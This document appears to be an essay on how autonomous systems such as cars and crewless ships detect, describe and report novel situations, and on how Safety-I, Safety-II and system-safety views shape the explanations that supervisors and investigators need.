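Detecting that something is new, describing it and adapting to it are separate abilities. A supervisor needs the description most, because she can't tell where to look from an alert alone.

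*RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022) tested a program of the same name in a simple game based on Minecraft. The program could adapt while describing very little. It plans a series of steps and checks after each one whether the expected result has occurred. In one test, rubber came only from a new kind of tree with a tap placed in front of it, so the program's usual step for getting rubber failed. The program then experimented until it found a way to make the step work.

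RAPid-Learn took about 28,500 moves to learn the task, after which it succeeded 95 percent of the time. Two comparison methods never learned it. In an easier test with two changes at once, RAPid-Learn needed about 4,000 moves, while the other two methods needed 176,000 and 808,000.

RAPid-Learn could at least report which step had failed. It could also name the new tree, but only because the game supplied the name, which a camera would not do. The program responds only to changes that block its plan. If a rover that worked this way reached its waypoint as planned, it would not detect that someone had moved a waste drum beside the route.

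In Monopoly, too, an agent could detect fewer changes and still win more games. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports results from SAIL-ON's independent evaluator for an agent that won 76 percent of its games before any changes to the game. In one group of difficult changes, it detected 32 percent and won 82 percent of its games. In another, it detected 48 percent but won 29 percent.

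Holder and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the whole programme, that agents could perform well after a change without detecting it accurately, and that describing the change did little to help them adapt. Liu and colleagues argue instead that an agent must work out what is new before it can respond. In their example, a robot that greets hotel guests should ask a new guest's name, ignore a delivery driver and alert the staff if an animal walks in.

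Both may be right about their own cases. A game-playing program can try thousands of moves and keep what works, but a ship can't experiment 28,500 times when there is an unfamiliar object ahead. It may have to choose correctly the first time, and its supervisor needs to know what the object is. Engineers who measure only how well a system adapts will have little reason to build the part that reports this to the supervisor.

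Some recent work on driving does produce a description. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in words. The model processes a video up to a cut-off, determines what the car should do next, and compares this with what the car did. In one example, it identifies a stop sign as a picture on a billboard and determines that the car should continue. The car stops, and the model reports the mismatch.

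That report gives the supervisor a fact (the car stopped), a foil (it should have continued) and the reason for the difference. It also separates whether the scene is unusual from whether the car made a mistake, which a novelty score does not do. The billboard scene is unusual whatever the car does, but the car makes a mistake only if it stops.

The method classified 83 percent of 235 computer-generated clips correctly, compared with 74.5 percent when the same model simply classified the whole video. No supervisors rated the explanations. In one version of the test, the model typically took 47 seconds per clip, far too slow to give a warning but fast enough to answer a question afterwards.

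### A poor alarm can be a useful answer

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if novelty is rare. In an invented example, a car has 10,000 encounters, of which 10 are novel. Its detector catches 90 percent of the novel encounters and wrongly flags 1 percent of the ordinary ones. Supervisors ask about 1,000 surprising events, of which one in five is novel.

| | Every encounter | Events supervisors ask about |
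|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Novel | 10 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 180 |
| False flags | 100 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 96% |

The detector would raise about eleven false alarms for every correct one if it ran continuously. When a supervisor is surprised by an event and asks whether it was new to the system, the same detector's flag would nearly always be right, because the supervisor's surprise has already filtered out most of the ordinary encounters.

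SAIL-ON's scores can't show this problem, because every trial contained a novelty. An agent could score well and still produce mostly false alarms on a road where almost nothing is new.

It therefore makes sense to store the score for every encounter and show it on request, even if the detector is too unreliable to sound an alarm. The makers would need to set the threshold for calling an encounter new in advance, or at least show how the score compares with scores from ordinary encounters. Otherwise an engineer could choose a threshold after an accident to make the event look new or familiar.

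### Do the error rates stay the same?

The 96 percent figure assumes that the detector makes mistakes as rarely on surprising events as on ordinary ones. This is doubtful, because supervisors tend to ask about odd events, and odd but familiar events are the most likely to get a high score by mistake. If the detector wrongly flagged 20 percent of them instead of 1 percent, only 53 percent of its flags would be right.

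The detection rate could fall as well. If a flag makes the car slow down or request help, some novel encounters will never turn into surprises. The events that supervisors ask about will then include more of the ones the detector missed. With a detection rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, 38 percent of flags would be right. (The rates could also move the other way, if the novelties that surprise people are the most obvious ones.)

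Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, found a shift of this kind in monitors that predict a driving program's errors. They measured how often a monitor gave a randomly chosen error a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For errors defined as heading more than 10 degrees away from an expert driver's direction, the monitors scored up to 0.925 over all drives but close to 0.5 on sharp curves, where such errors were most common.

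The monitors had mostly learned to tell turns from straight roads. Their average scores were excellent because errors were rare on straight roads, but they could hardly tell a good turn from a bad one. A supervisor is more likely to ask about a bad turn than a straight road, so the average would make her far too confident in the monitor. These monitors predicted errors rather than novelty, but a novelty detector could fail in the same way.

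Advani and colleagues also tested whether novelty itself predicts errors. For a program that plans the car's path, two novelty scores reached only 0.500 and 0.526. For a program that maps the lanes, the best novelty score reached 0.729. The test drives came from the same collections as the training drives, so few scenes may have been very new. Still, a supervisor should not conclude that the software made a mistake just because a situation was new, or that a familiar situation was safe.

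Error rates also depend on the type of event. In one version of Adejumo and colleagues' test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture of a stop sign, but only 19 of 40 missed hazards, such as driving over a fire hose. It wrongly flagged 16 of 125 correct actions. At these rates, if one in five of the events a supervisor asked about were needless reactions and the rest were correct actions, about 64 percent of the flags would be right. If the mistakes were all missed hazards instead, about 48 percent would be right.

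So a flag is probably still more trustworthy after a surprise than as a running alarm, but 96 percent is too optimistic. If one in five events is novel, a detector that flagged events at random would be right 20 percent of the time, so a flag is informative only if it is right more often than that. A company could test this by collecting the events its supervisors asked about, having people who know the training data decide which were novel, and comparing their decisions with the flags.

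### When the software is confident because it notices nothing

A system can miss that an object is new and still be entirely confident. Ordinary image classifiers can choose only from the classes they were trained on, so they give a new kind of object one of the old labels, as Holder and colleagues note. If a sauna looks slightly like a houseboat and nothing like a ferry or a buoy, the classifier may report a houseboat with 99 percent confidence. The figure means only that "houseboat" fits much better than the other labels.

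Researchers have known since at least 2015 that image networks can give confident labels to pictures that people cannot recognise. Holder and colleagues cite a paper from that year by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, which reported this result.

In failures like this, the label is wrong but steady, so it lacks even the sign of trouble that the changing labels gave at Tempe. A supervisor who asks will be told that the software was highly confident and that the situation was not new.

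The same error rates determine how far supervisors can trust that "no." With the original invented figures, about 2.5 percent of the unflagged events that supervisors ask about would be novel. With a detection rate of 50 percent and a false alarm rate of 20 percent, the share would be nearly 14 percent. The software should therefore report that it *detected* nothing new, and show the supervisor the image and the closest match from its training data. A ship's master could then see that the software had matched a sauna to a houseboat.

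### Handing over when the software is unsure

*Approvable AI for Autonomous Ships* (Murray, Rødseth and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a ship hand over control to a person in a remote control centre when its AI is very uncertain. Nobody can test a ship's AI in every possible situation, and an operator can't stay alert through hours of uneventful sailing. Under this proposal, the AI doesn't have to handle every situation, as long as it recognises its limits in time to alert someone.

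One way to measure uncertainty is to run a neural network several times on the same image, each time with a different random part switched off. The more the answers vary, the higher the uncertainty, and if they vary widely, the ship hands over control.

An AI's uncertainty can be high because its data is noisy, as in fog, or because it was trained on too few similar scenes. In fog, the operator might slow the ship and rely more on radar. If the scene is clear but unlike the AI's training data, she can identify the object herself from the camera picture.

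The proposal depends on unfamiliar scenes making the AI uncertain, as Murray and colleagues expect. But if every run of the network labels the sauna a houseboat, the ship keeps control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that uncertainty in neural networks is hard to measure and call for extensive testing of whether the AI can identify its limits.

A separate monitor could catch some cases in which the main software is confidently wrong. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a car's surroundings once or twice a second and passes control to a fail-safe system when it detects something abnormal with high confidence. A confident error by the driving software can therefore go uncorrected if the monitor detects the abnormality with only low confidence. Recording these low-confidence detections would at least let a supervisor examine them afterwards.

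Handing control to a person also takes time. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, cite experiments on inland vessels suggesting that a takeover can take more than 20 seconds even in simple conditions. At 10 knots, a ship travels about 100 metres in that time. They also cite a survey indicating that a person on a merchant ship may need minutes to respond and understand the situation.

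Christensen and colleagues therefore built a system that acts while the operator gets ready to take over. A fast detector raises an alert when a camera image looks unlike past images. A slower vision-language model then interprets the scene and either chooses a cautious route from a list of those that stay in open water or holds the vessel in place. The model briefly explains its choice, and the operator can take over with a joystick at any time.

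This design combines detection, description and a temporary response. The vision-language model can recognise, for example, that a diver's flag means there are people in the water, which a planner that uses only distances and speeds would miss. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower models. In scenes with a fire, the system kept the vessel further away than simple geometric rules did. The whole sequence, from alert to human takeover, worked in a trial on the water.

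The design also makes false alarms less disruptive. If a false alarm only makes the vessel hold its position for a few seconds, its makers can set a lower threshold and catch more new situations. In a busy channel, though, an unexpected stop could itself be dangerous. And if every alert still calls an operator who is watching several ships, she will spend much of her time on false alarms.

The slower model starts only after the fast detector raises an alert, so if the detector failed to raise one, the operator would get neither a manoeuvre nor an explanation. Christensen and colleagues had only a little evidence that their detector works at sea. Before approving a ship that relies on such alerts, an authority could use SAIL-ON's method and have independent testers introduce changes the designers do not know about. The testers should count how often the ship carried on without alerting anyone,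 as well as how often it handed over correctly.

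## How views of safety change the explanation asked for

In a hypothetical case, a crewless cargo ship is following its planned route through a fjord at dusk while an operator watches from a control centre ashore. The ship's cameras pick up something low and dark about 900 metres ahead that the software cannot classify, and the ship turns to starboard onto a new route that should clear the object by 150 metres. But the software calculated this route as if the object were stationary, and a current is carrying the object towards the route at half a metre per second. At 10 knots, the ship will take about three minutes to draw level with the object, which by then will have drifted about 90 metres, leaving a gap of only 60 metres.

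The turn surprises the operator. She sees on the camera that the object is moving and tells the ship to pass farther from it. The ship passes the object, a piece of walkway from a fish farm, at 120 metres.

Although the ship didn't hit anything, safety specialists would disagree about what needs explaining. Some would check the detour against the rules, some would ask how the operator carried it out successfully, and others would ask why so much depended on her.

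### Studying failures or studying successes

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel coined the terms Safety-I and Safety-II. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from the organisation that manages Europe's air traffic network, sets out his argument.

Under Safety-I, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong. People count mainly as a hazard, and accidents happen because something failed or malfunctioned. Investigators therefore look for the cause, and managers then remove it or put a barrier in its way.

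The white paper's main objection to Safety-I is that it ignores most of what happens. If one operation in 10,000 fails, investigators using Safety-I study that failure and learn nothing from the other 9,999 operations. They assume those went well because everyone followed the procedures. In practice, people constantly adjust their work to make up for shortages of time, materials or information. Safety-II therefore defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions. Since the same adjustments lead to both successes and failures, an investigator should begin by finding out how the job usually goes right.

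Lawton (2018), in *It Ain't What You Do (But the Way That You Do It)*, argues that hospitals should not dismiss Safety-I just because some of what they do in its name falls short of its original principles. The engineer Nancy Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, doubts that anyone practises Safety-I as Hollnagel describes it. Hospitals don't wait for an outbreak before they sterilise their instruments, and engineers have always tried to prevent accidents. This is a good reply to the charge that Safety-I only reacts, though the white paper acknowledges that it also responds to risks before they cause harm. Without that charge, Safety-I is the view that safety comes from foreseeing what can go wrong and preventing it, which is how most rulebooks work.

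Leveson's main objection to Safety-II is that "going right" is too vague. A chemical plant that meets its daily quota more often has more things going right, even if it also releases more toxic waste. Past success can also make an unsafe system or practice look safe. Hospitals used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before it gave a patient a massive overdose. Similarly, when people skip a step and nothing bad happens, they come to believe that skipping it is safe.

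A simple calculation supports her view. If one detour in 100 around an unidentified object were dangerous, our ship would still have about a 5 percent chance of having steered around 300 such objects without trouble.

But Safety-II requires more than a count of successes. An account of how those 300 detours worked might show that operators had widened the turn in 40 of them, which would be a clear warning. Leveson replies that investigators already know why things normally go right, since a car stops because the driver presses the brake. That is true of brakes but less true of software that learned from examples. It is well worth asking why such software works, because its makers may know that it usually avoids boats without knowing what it relies on to do so. The driving monitors that Advani and colleagues tested had excellent average scores mostly because they could tell turns from straight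 roads.

### Constraints and wrong models

Leveson's own view is system safety, whose newest form she calls Safety-III. It defines safety as freedom from losses that the people affected consider unacceptable. A hazard is a system state that can lead to such a loss, for example when a ship is on a course that will take it too close to something. Designers set constraints to keep the system out of hazardous states, and people, organisations and equipment help to enforce them. After an accident, the investigator asks why these controls did not prevent it. Leveson rejects the idea of a single root cause.

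As Dobbe summarises the theory, whoever or whatever controls a process needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the process and a model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen because the model does not match the process. The controller may then do the wrong thing, do nothing, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late.

Leveson describes a real case in which a hospital nurse did not give a patient a medication before surgery, and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, but this type of surgery was new to the hospital and required it. Nobody had told the nurse, the electronic record did not show whose job it was, and everyone thought somebody else was doing it. "The nurse forgot the medication" would have been a poor explanation, because the next nurse would have had the same wrong understanding of the task. The hospital investigated with Leveson's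 methods only after the medication had been missed three times.

The white paper objects to this approach too. It groups Leveson's accident model with those that work backwards from an outcome to its causes, and argues that constraining normal work also prevents the adjustments that make work succeed. According to the Surfing Complexity blog post *Safe by design?* (2020), Leveson thinks it is dangerous to depend on people adapting, while resilience engineers, whose field Safety-II comes from, think it is inevitable.

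Leveson takes a milder position in her 2026 paper. She wants people kept in systems because they can handle unexpected events, and she doesn't object to them varying how they work within safe limits. Some constraints, such as the rule that pilots lock the cockpit door, are worth having even if they occasionally do harm. But people can adapt only if the design lets them tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time to use it, and intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, well-trained operators tried to respond after the tsunami, but the flood had knocked out the electricity for their instruments and controls.

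She concedes that designers cannot provide information and controls for every unforeseen event, so people will never be able to rescue every situation. Resilience engineers would presumably agree. The remaining disagreement is about whether to study people's adjustments first or the design that allows them.

### Two accounts of the control centre

This difference affects how researchers think about the operator's workplace. Veitch, Kaland and Alsos (2021), in *Design for Resilient Human-System Interaction in Autonomy*, describe the design of a control centre at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology for crewless ships. They treat the operators as the source of the system's resilience. If the software cannot solve a navigation problem, the ship enters a safe state and stays there until an operator has dealt with the problem. They also want operators to be able to act before a problem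 arises, which is close to Safety-II.

The researchers studied similar jobs, including those of air traffic controllers who run airports remotely. These controllers turned on sound from the airfield to hear the aircraft engines. A designer working from a list of required data might never have thought of engine noise. An operator who can hear a ship's engine slow down may also need one fewer explanation.

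Operators had little input into the design because the job barely existed yet. Six university staff took part in the first workshop and 13 people in the second, including one experienced marine navigator, who joined remotely. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that more seafarers would have helped. They also leave operators' detailed information needs to other work, and they had not yet tested whether the design helped anyone handle surprises better.

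The BOAUT project defines the control centre's part in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The argument divides a broad claim, such as "the ship can deal with objects it cannot identify", into narrower claims with evidence for each. One might be that the ship always asks for help in time, for example by handing over control when the AI is uncertain, as Murray and colleagues propose. Another might be that an operator responds within 60 seconds.

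From this perspective, the operator is a component with a required performance. If she takes 90 seconds, the argument has a gap, however skilfully she then handles the object. After an event, the people who maintain the safety case need to know which of its claims the event supported and which it contradicted. In the fjord, the operator stepped in although the ship had sent no request for help. Veitch and colleagues could reasonably count that as resilience, but it weakens the safety case, because the ship depended on an intervention that nobody had claimed would happen.

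Each account leaves out something the other covers. An operator's skill may hide a weakness in the design until she is looking at another ship. But a safety case that lists only response times could lead a company to remove the open camera feed that let her notice the drift.

### One detour, three explanations

Suppose the company requires every planned route to clear unidentified objects by at least 100 metres. Suppose also that the ship used to stop and ask before going around such objects, but a recent software update changed this and nobody told the control centre. The three views would then produce quite different short answers to the operator's question:

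| View | Answer |
|---|---|
| Safety-I | Unidentified object ahead. Planned clearance 150 metres, required clearance 100 metres. Rule met. |
| Safety-II | Object detected at 900 metres, with open water to starboard. The ship could still have stopped as late as 300 metres away. The operator saw the object drifting and widened the turn. |
| System safety | The planned route keeps 100 metres clear only if the object drifts at less than 0.3 metres per second. Since the last update, the ship no longer asks before going around an unidentified object. |

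The Safety-I answer is the easiest to check, and it would suit an auditor. It is also the most dangerous answer to give the operator during the event, because it would have reassured her while the gap was closing. A good Safety-I investigator would look beyond "rule met", trace the problem to the assumption that the object was stationary, and have the engineers correct it. Uber's software made the same assumption about anything it labelled "other".

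Under Safety-I, explaining a novel event mostly means establishing whether the system was designed to handle it. If the walkway fell within the ship's operational design domain, the classifier should have recognised it. If it did not, the ship was operating outside the conditions its software was designed for. Either way, there is something to fix. But "unknown" may have been the correct label, in which case the classifier worked and the ship still needed rescuing. The white paper criticises Safety-I for assuming that a component either works or fails.

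Under Safety-I, uncertainty over alternatives would be another limit to check. The company might require the ship to ask for help whenever its two best routes have nearly the same cost. The explanation would give the difference in cost and whether the ship should have asked for help.

In Safety-II, an unidentified object is a normal part of the job. The operator may see several a week, so the investigator would compare this detour with the others. The comparison might show that the wider turn worked only because there was no ferry to starboard and the operator was not busy with another ship. An explanation that left out these conditions would make the success look more repeatable than it was.

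Safety-II is also less about which route scored best than about which options remained open, and for how long. A route that scores slightly worse may be better if it leaves the ship room to stop. The cost-based explanations that ships' officers tried don't show this, because they compare routes at the moment of choice.

Safety-II does not fully fit the ship's software, because the white paper describes people as making adjustments and technology as designed to vary as little as possible. Safety-II is therefore more useful for explaining why the operator's wider turn worked than why the ship turned in the first place.

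System safety starts from the constraint that the ship must be at least 100 metres from the object *when it passes*. Nothing in the design enforced this, because the planner measured the distance to where the object had been. The planner's model was also wrong, since it treated a drifting object as fixed. The operator and her managers had wrong models too. She expected the ship to prompt her first, and they thought she knew about the update. The ship's software could report only the planner's mistake. An investigator would need update notices and training records to find the others.

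In this view, an event is always new to someone, because novelty is a mismatch between a model and the world. The question about alternative routes becomes whether each would still be safe if the software were wrong about the object. The route with 150 metres of clearance stays safe if the object drifts at up to just under 0.3 metres per second, and one with 250 metres would stay safe at up to just over 0.8. An operator could use those figures straight away by watching how fast the object moves.

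Most of the other material is useful only after the event. An operator with three minutes to act would want to know what the object was, where the ship was going and whether that was safe, whatever their view of safety. Hollnagel and Leveson write largely about how organisations manage and investigate safety, so their disagreement probably matters more for the next day's review than for what the screen should show during the event.

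The ship's designers could support the answers from all three views with a single record if it contained the rules that applied, the options and when each stopped being available, the planner's assumptions, and the software version. The last two are the easiest to forget, because neither the rule check nor the route map needs them.

### What standards and rules ask for

P7001 is a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) described it in *IEEE P7001* when it was still a draft. The draft lists five groups who need transparency: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it defines levels from 0 to 5 that an assessor can test a system against. "Transparency" here includes documents and records as well as live displays.

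Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, summarise the levels for users:

| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | General information about how the system works |
| 2 | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | Answers to "why?" about specific cases |
| 4 | Answers to "what if?" |
| 5 | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

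In the fjord, a level 3 system could have told the operator that the ship was avoiding an unidentified object. At level 4, she could have asked what would happen if the object drifted towards the ship, and the answer might have exposed the planner's mistake. But she would have had to think of the question, and the experiments with drivers suggest that people often don't. Level 5 could easily overload someone watching several ships.

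A control centre operator does not fit neatly into any of the five groups. Winfield and colleagues describe users as non-experts, and certifiers, investigators and lawyers as experts. The operator is a trained user who needs a quick answer during the event and, afterwards, much of what an investigator needs. Winfield and colleagues want investigators to have details of the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, of the system's internal decisions. Winikoff and colleagues cite interviews in which people took on different roles' viewpoints at different times. A company might therefore do better to set levels for each stage of the work than for each type of person.

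Winikoff and colleagues also find that P7001 gives little guidance on explanation itself. It omits "why not?" and contrastive questions, the system's confidence, and whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning, all of which their scoresheet adds. The scoresheet also includes a question they call "how to still be?", about what could change without changing the outcome. An investigator taking a Safety-II view would ask a similar question about a success. If almost any change would have made the detour fail, it worked by luck.

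The scoresheet assesses what a system can explain, so a system could get a perfect score even if nobody had told the control centre about the update. System safety also requires explanations from the organisation around the system.

The National Physical Laboratory made a stronger recommendation to British law reformers: decision-making systems should be "available, and able, to be interrogated post-incident", with key data stored from before, during and after an accident. Omeiza and Kunze, in *Explainability*, quote this from a Law Commission consultation paper on automated vehicles and complain that the consultation paper did not give more detailed requirements.

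Being able to rerun a system's software is more useful than having a log, because an investigator can change the inputs and see what the software would have done. In the fjord case, she could rerun the encounter with a moving object. To do this, she needs the software as it was that day. If engineers have since corrected the planner, the new version would respond correctly, and she might conclude that the ship had never had a problem. Engineers who follow Safety-I by finding and fixing faults quickly can destroy evidence that investigators taking the other views need, unless somebody first saves a copy of the software.

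The international code for autonomous cargo ships remains voluntary. The IMO describes it as goal-based, meaning that it sets the same level of safety as for a conventional ship without prescribing every detail of the design. This suits a safety case, since a company that chooses its own design has to argue that the design is safe enough.

*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, from the NUS Centre for International Law, reports that an advanced draft of the code defined autonomous ships as those whose systems were designed and proved to be controlled without human assistance. Such proof covers only the conditions someone thought to test, so a ship could meet the definition and still need an operator's help with something untested, such as a drifting walkway.

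The IMO still has time to learn from cases like this. Its safety committee was due to set up a working group in December 2026 to plan an "experience-building phase", according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). Work on a mandatory version of the code is due to continue in 2028, and the IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030.

What the IMO learns in those years will depend on what it asks companies to report. If it collects reports only of accidents and broken rules, the detour in the fjord will not appear, because the planned route met the rule and the ship hit nothing. Under Safety-II, companies would also report a sample of successful detours. Under system safety, they would add every case in which an operator or the software had a wrong model, whether or not it led to harm.

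Companies may be reluctant to report events such as detours. Leveson describes industries in which agencies or payers rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Reported incidents fell, but serious accidents increased, because people hid the minor events that others could have learned from. The IMO would therefore need to make sure that reporting many detours did not make a company look worse than one that left them unreported.

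The code's minimum storage period of 30 days may be enough to investigate one event, but if a ship meets few unidentified objects, its records from that period would contain little to compare the event with. Keeping a short extract from every detour for several years would solve this and take little storage.

### A link that nobody has measured

All of this assumes that people who hold different views of safety ask for different explanations. This is plausible, but no study seems to have tested it. The interviews with 16 people in the nuclear industry recorded what they wanted to know, but such a study would also need to record their views of safety.

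The other half is a measure of each person's view of safety. Researchers could describe several incidents and have participants divide a fixed budget between tightening the rules, giving operators more freedom and training, and improving how information reaches the people who need it. The fixed budget would make participants choose. Asking whether they agree with Safety-II would not work, because few would object to either preventing failures or learning from success.

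The same people would supervise simulated ships some weeks later, so that the first task would not influence the second. They would all face the same events, including a detour around an unidentified object, and could ask any question during and after each event. Assessors who did not know how each person had spent the budget would sort the questions into three groups, covering rules, options and adjustments, and constraints and wrong models.

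About 85 participants would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a moderate link (a correlation of 0.3) between people's views of safety and the questions they ask. The participants should be ships' officers or control centre operators. Accident investigators would need a separate group, because their job may affect both their views and their questions, and including them with the others would confuse the results.

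A correlation would still not show that an operator's view of safety causes the questions. To test that, researchers could randomly assign half the operators to a few weeks of debriefings about what went right and the other half to debriefings about faults and broken rules, then compare the questions each group asked. The simulator should also include some bad detours that operators ought to stop. Otherwise the study would show which explanations people request, but not whether those explanations help them notice a drifting object in time.
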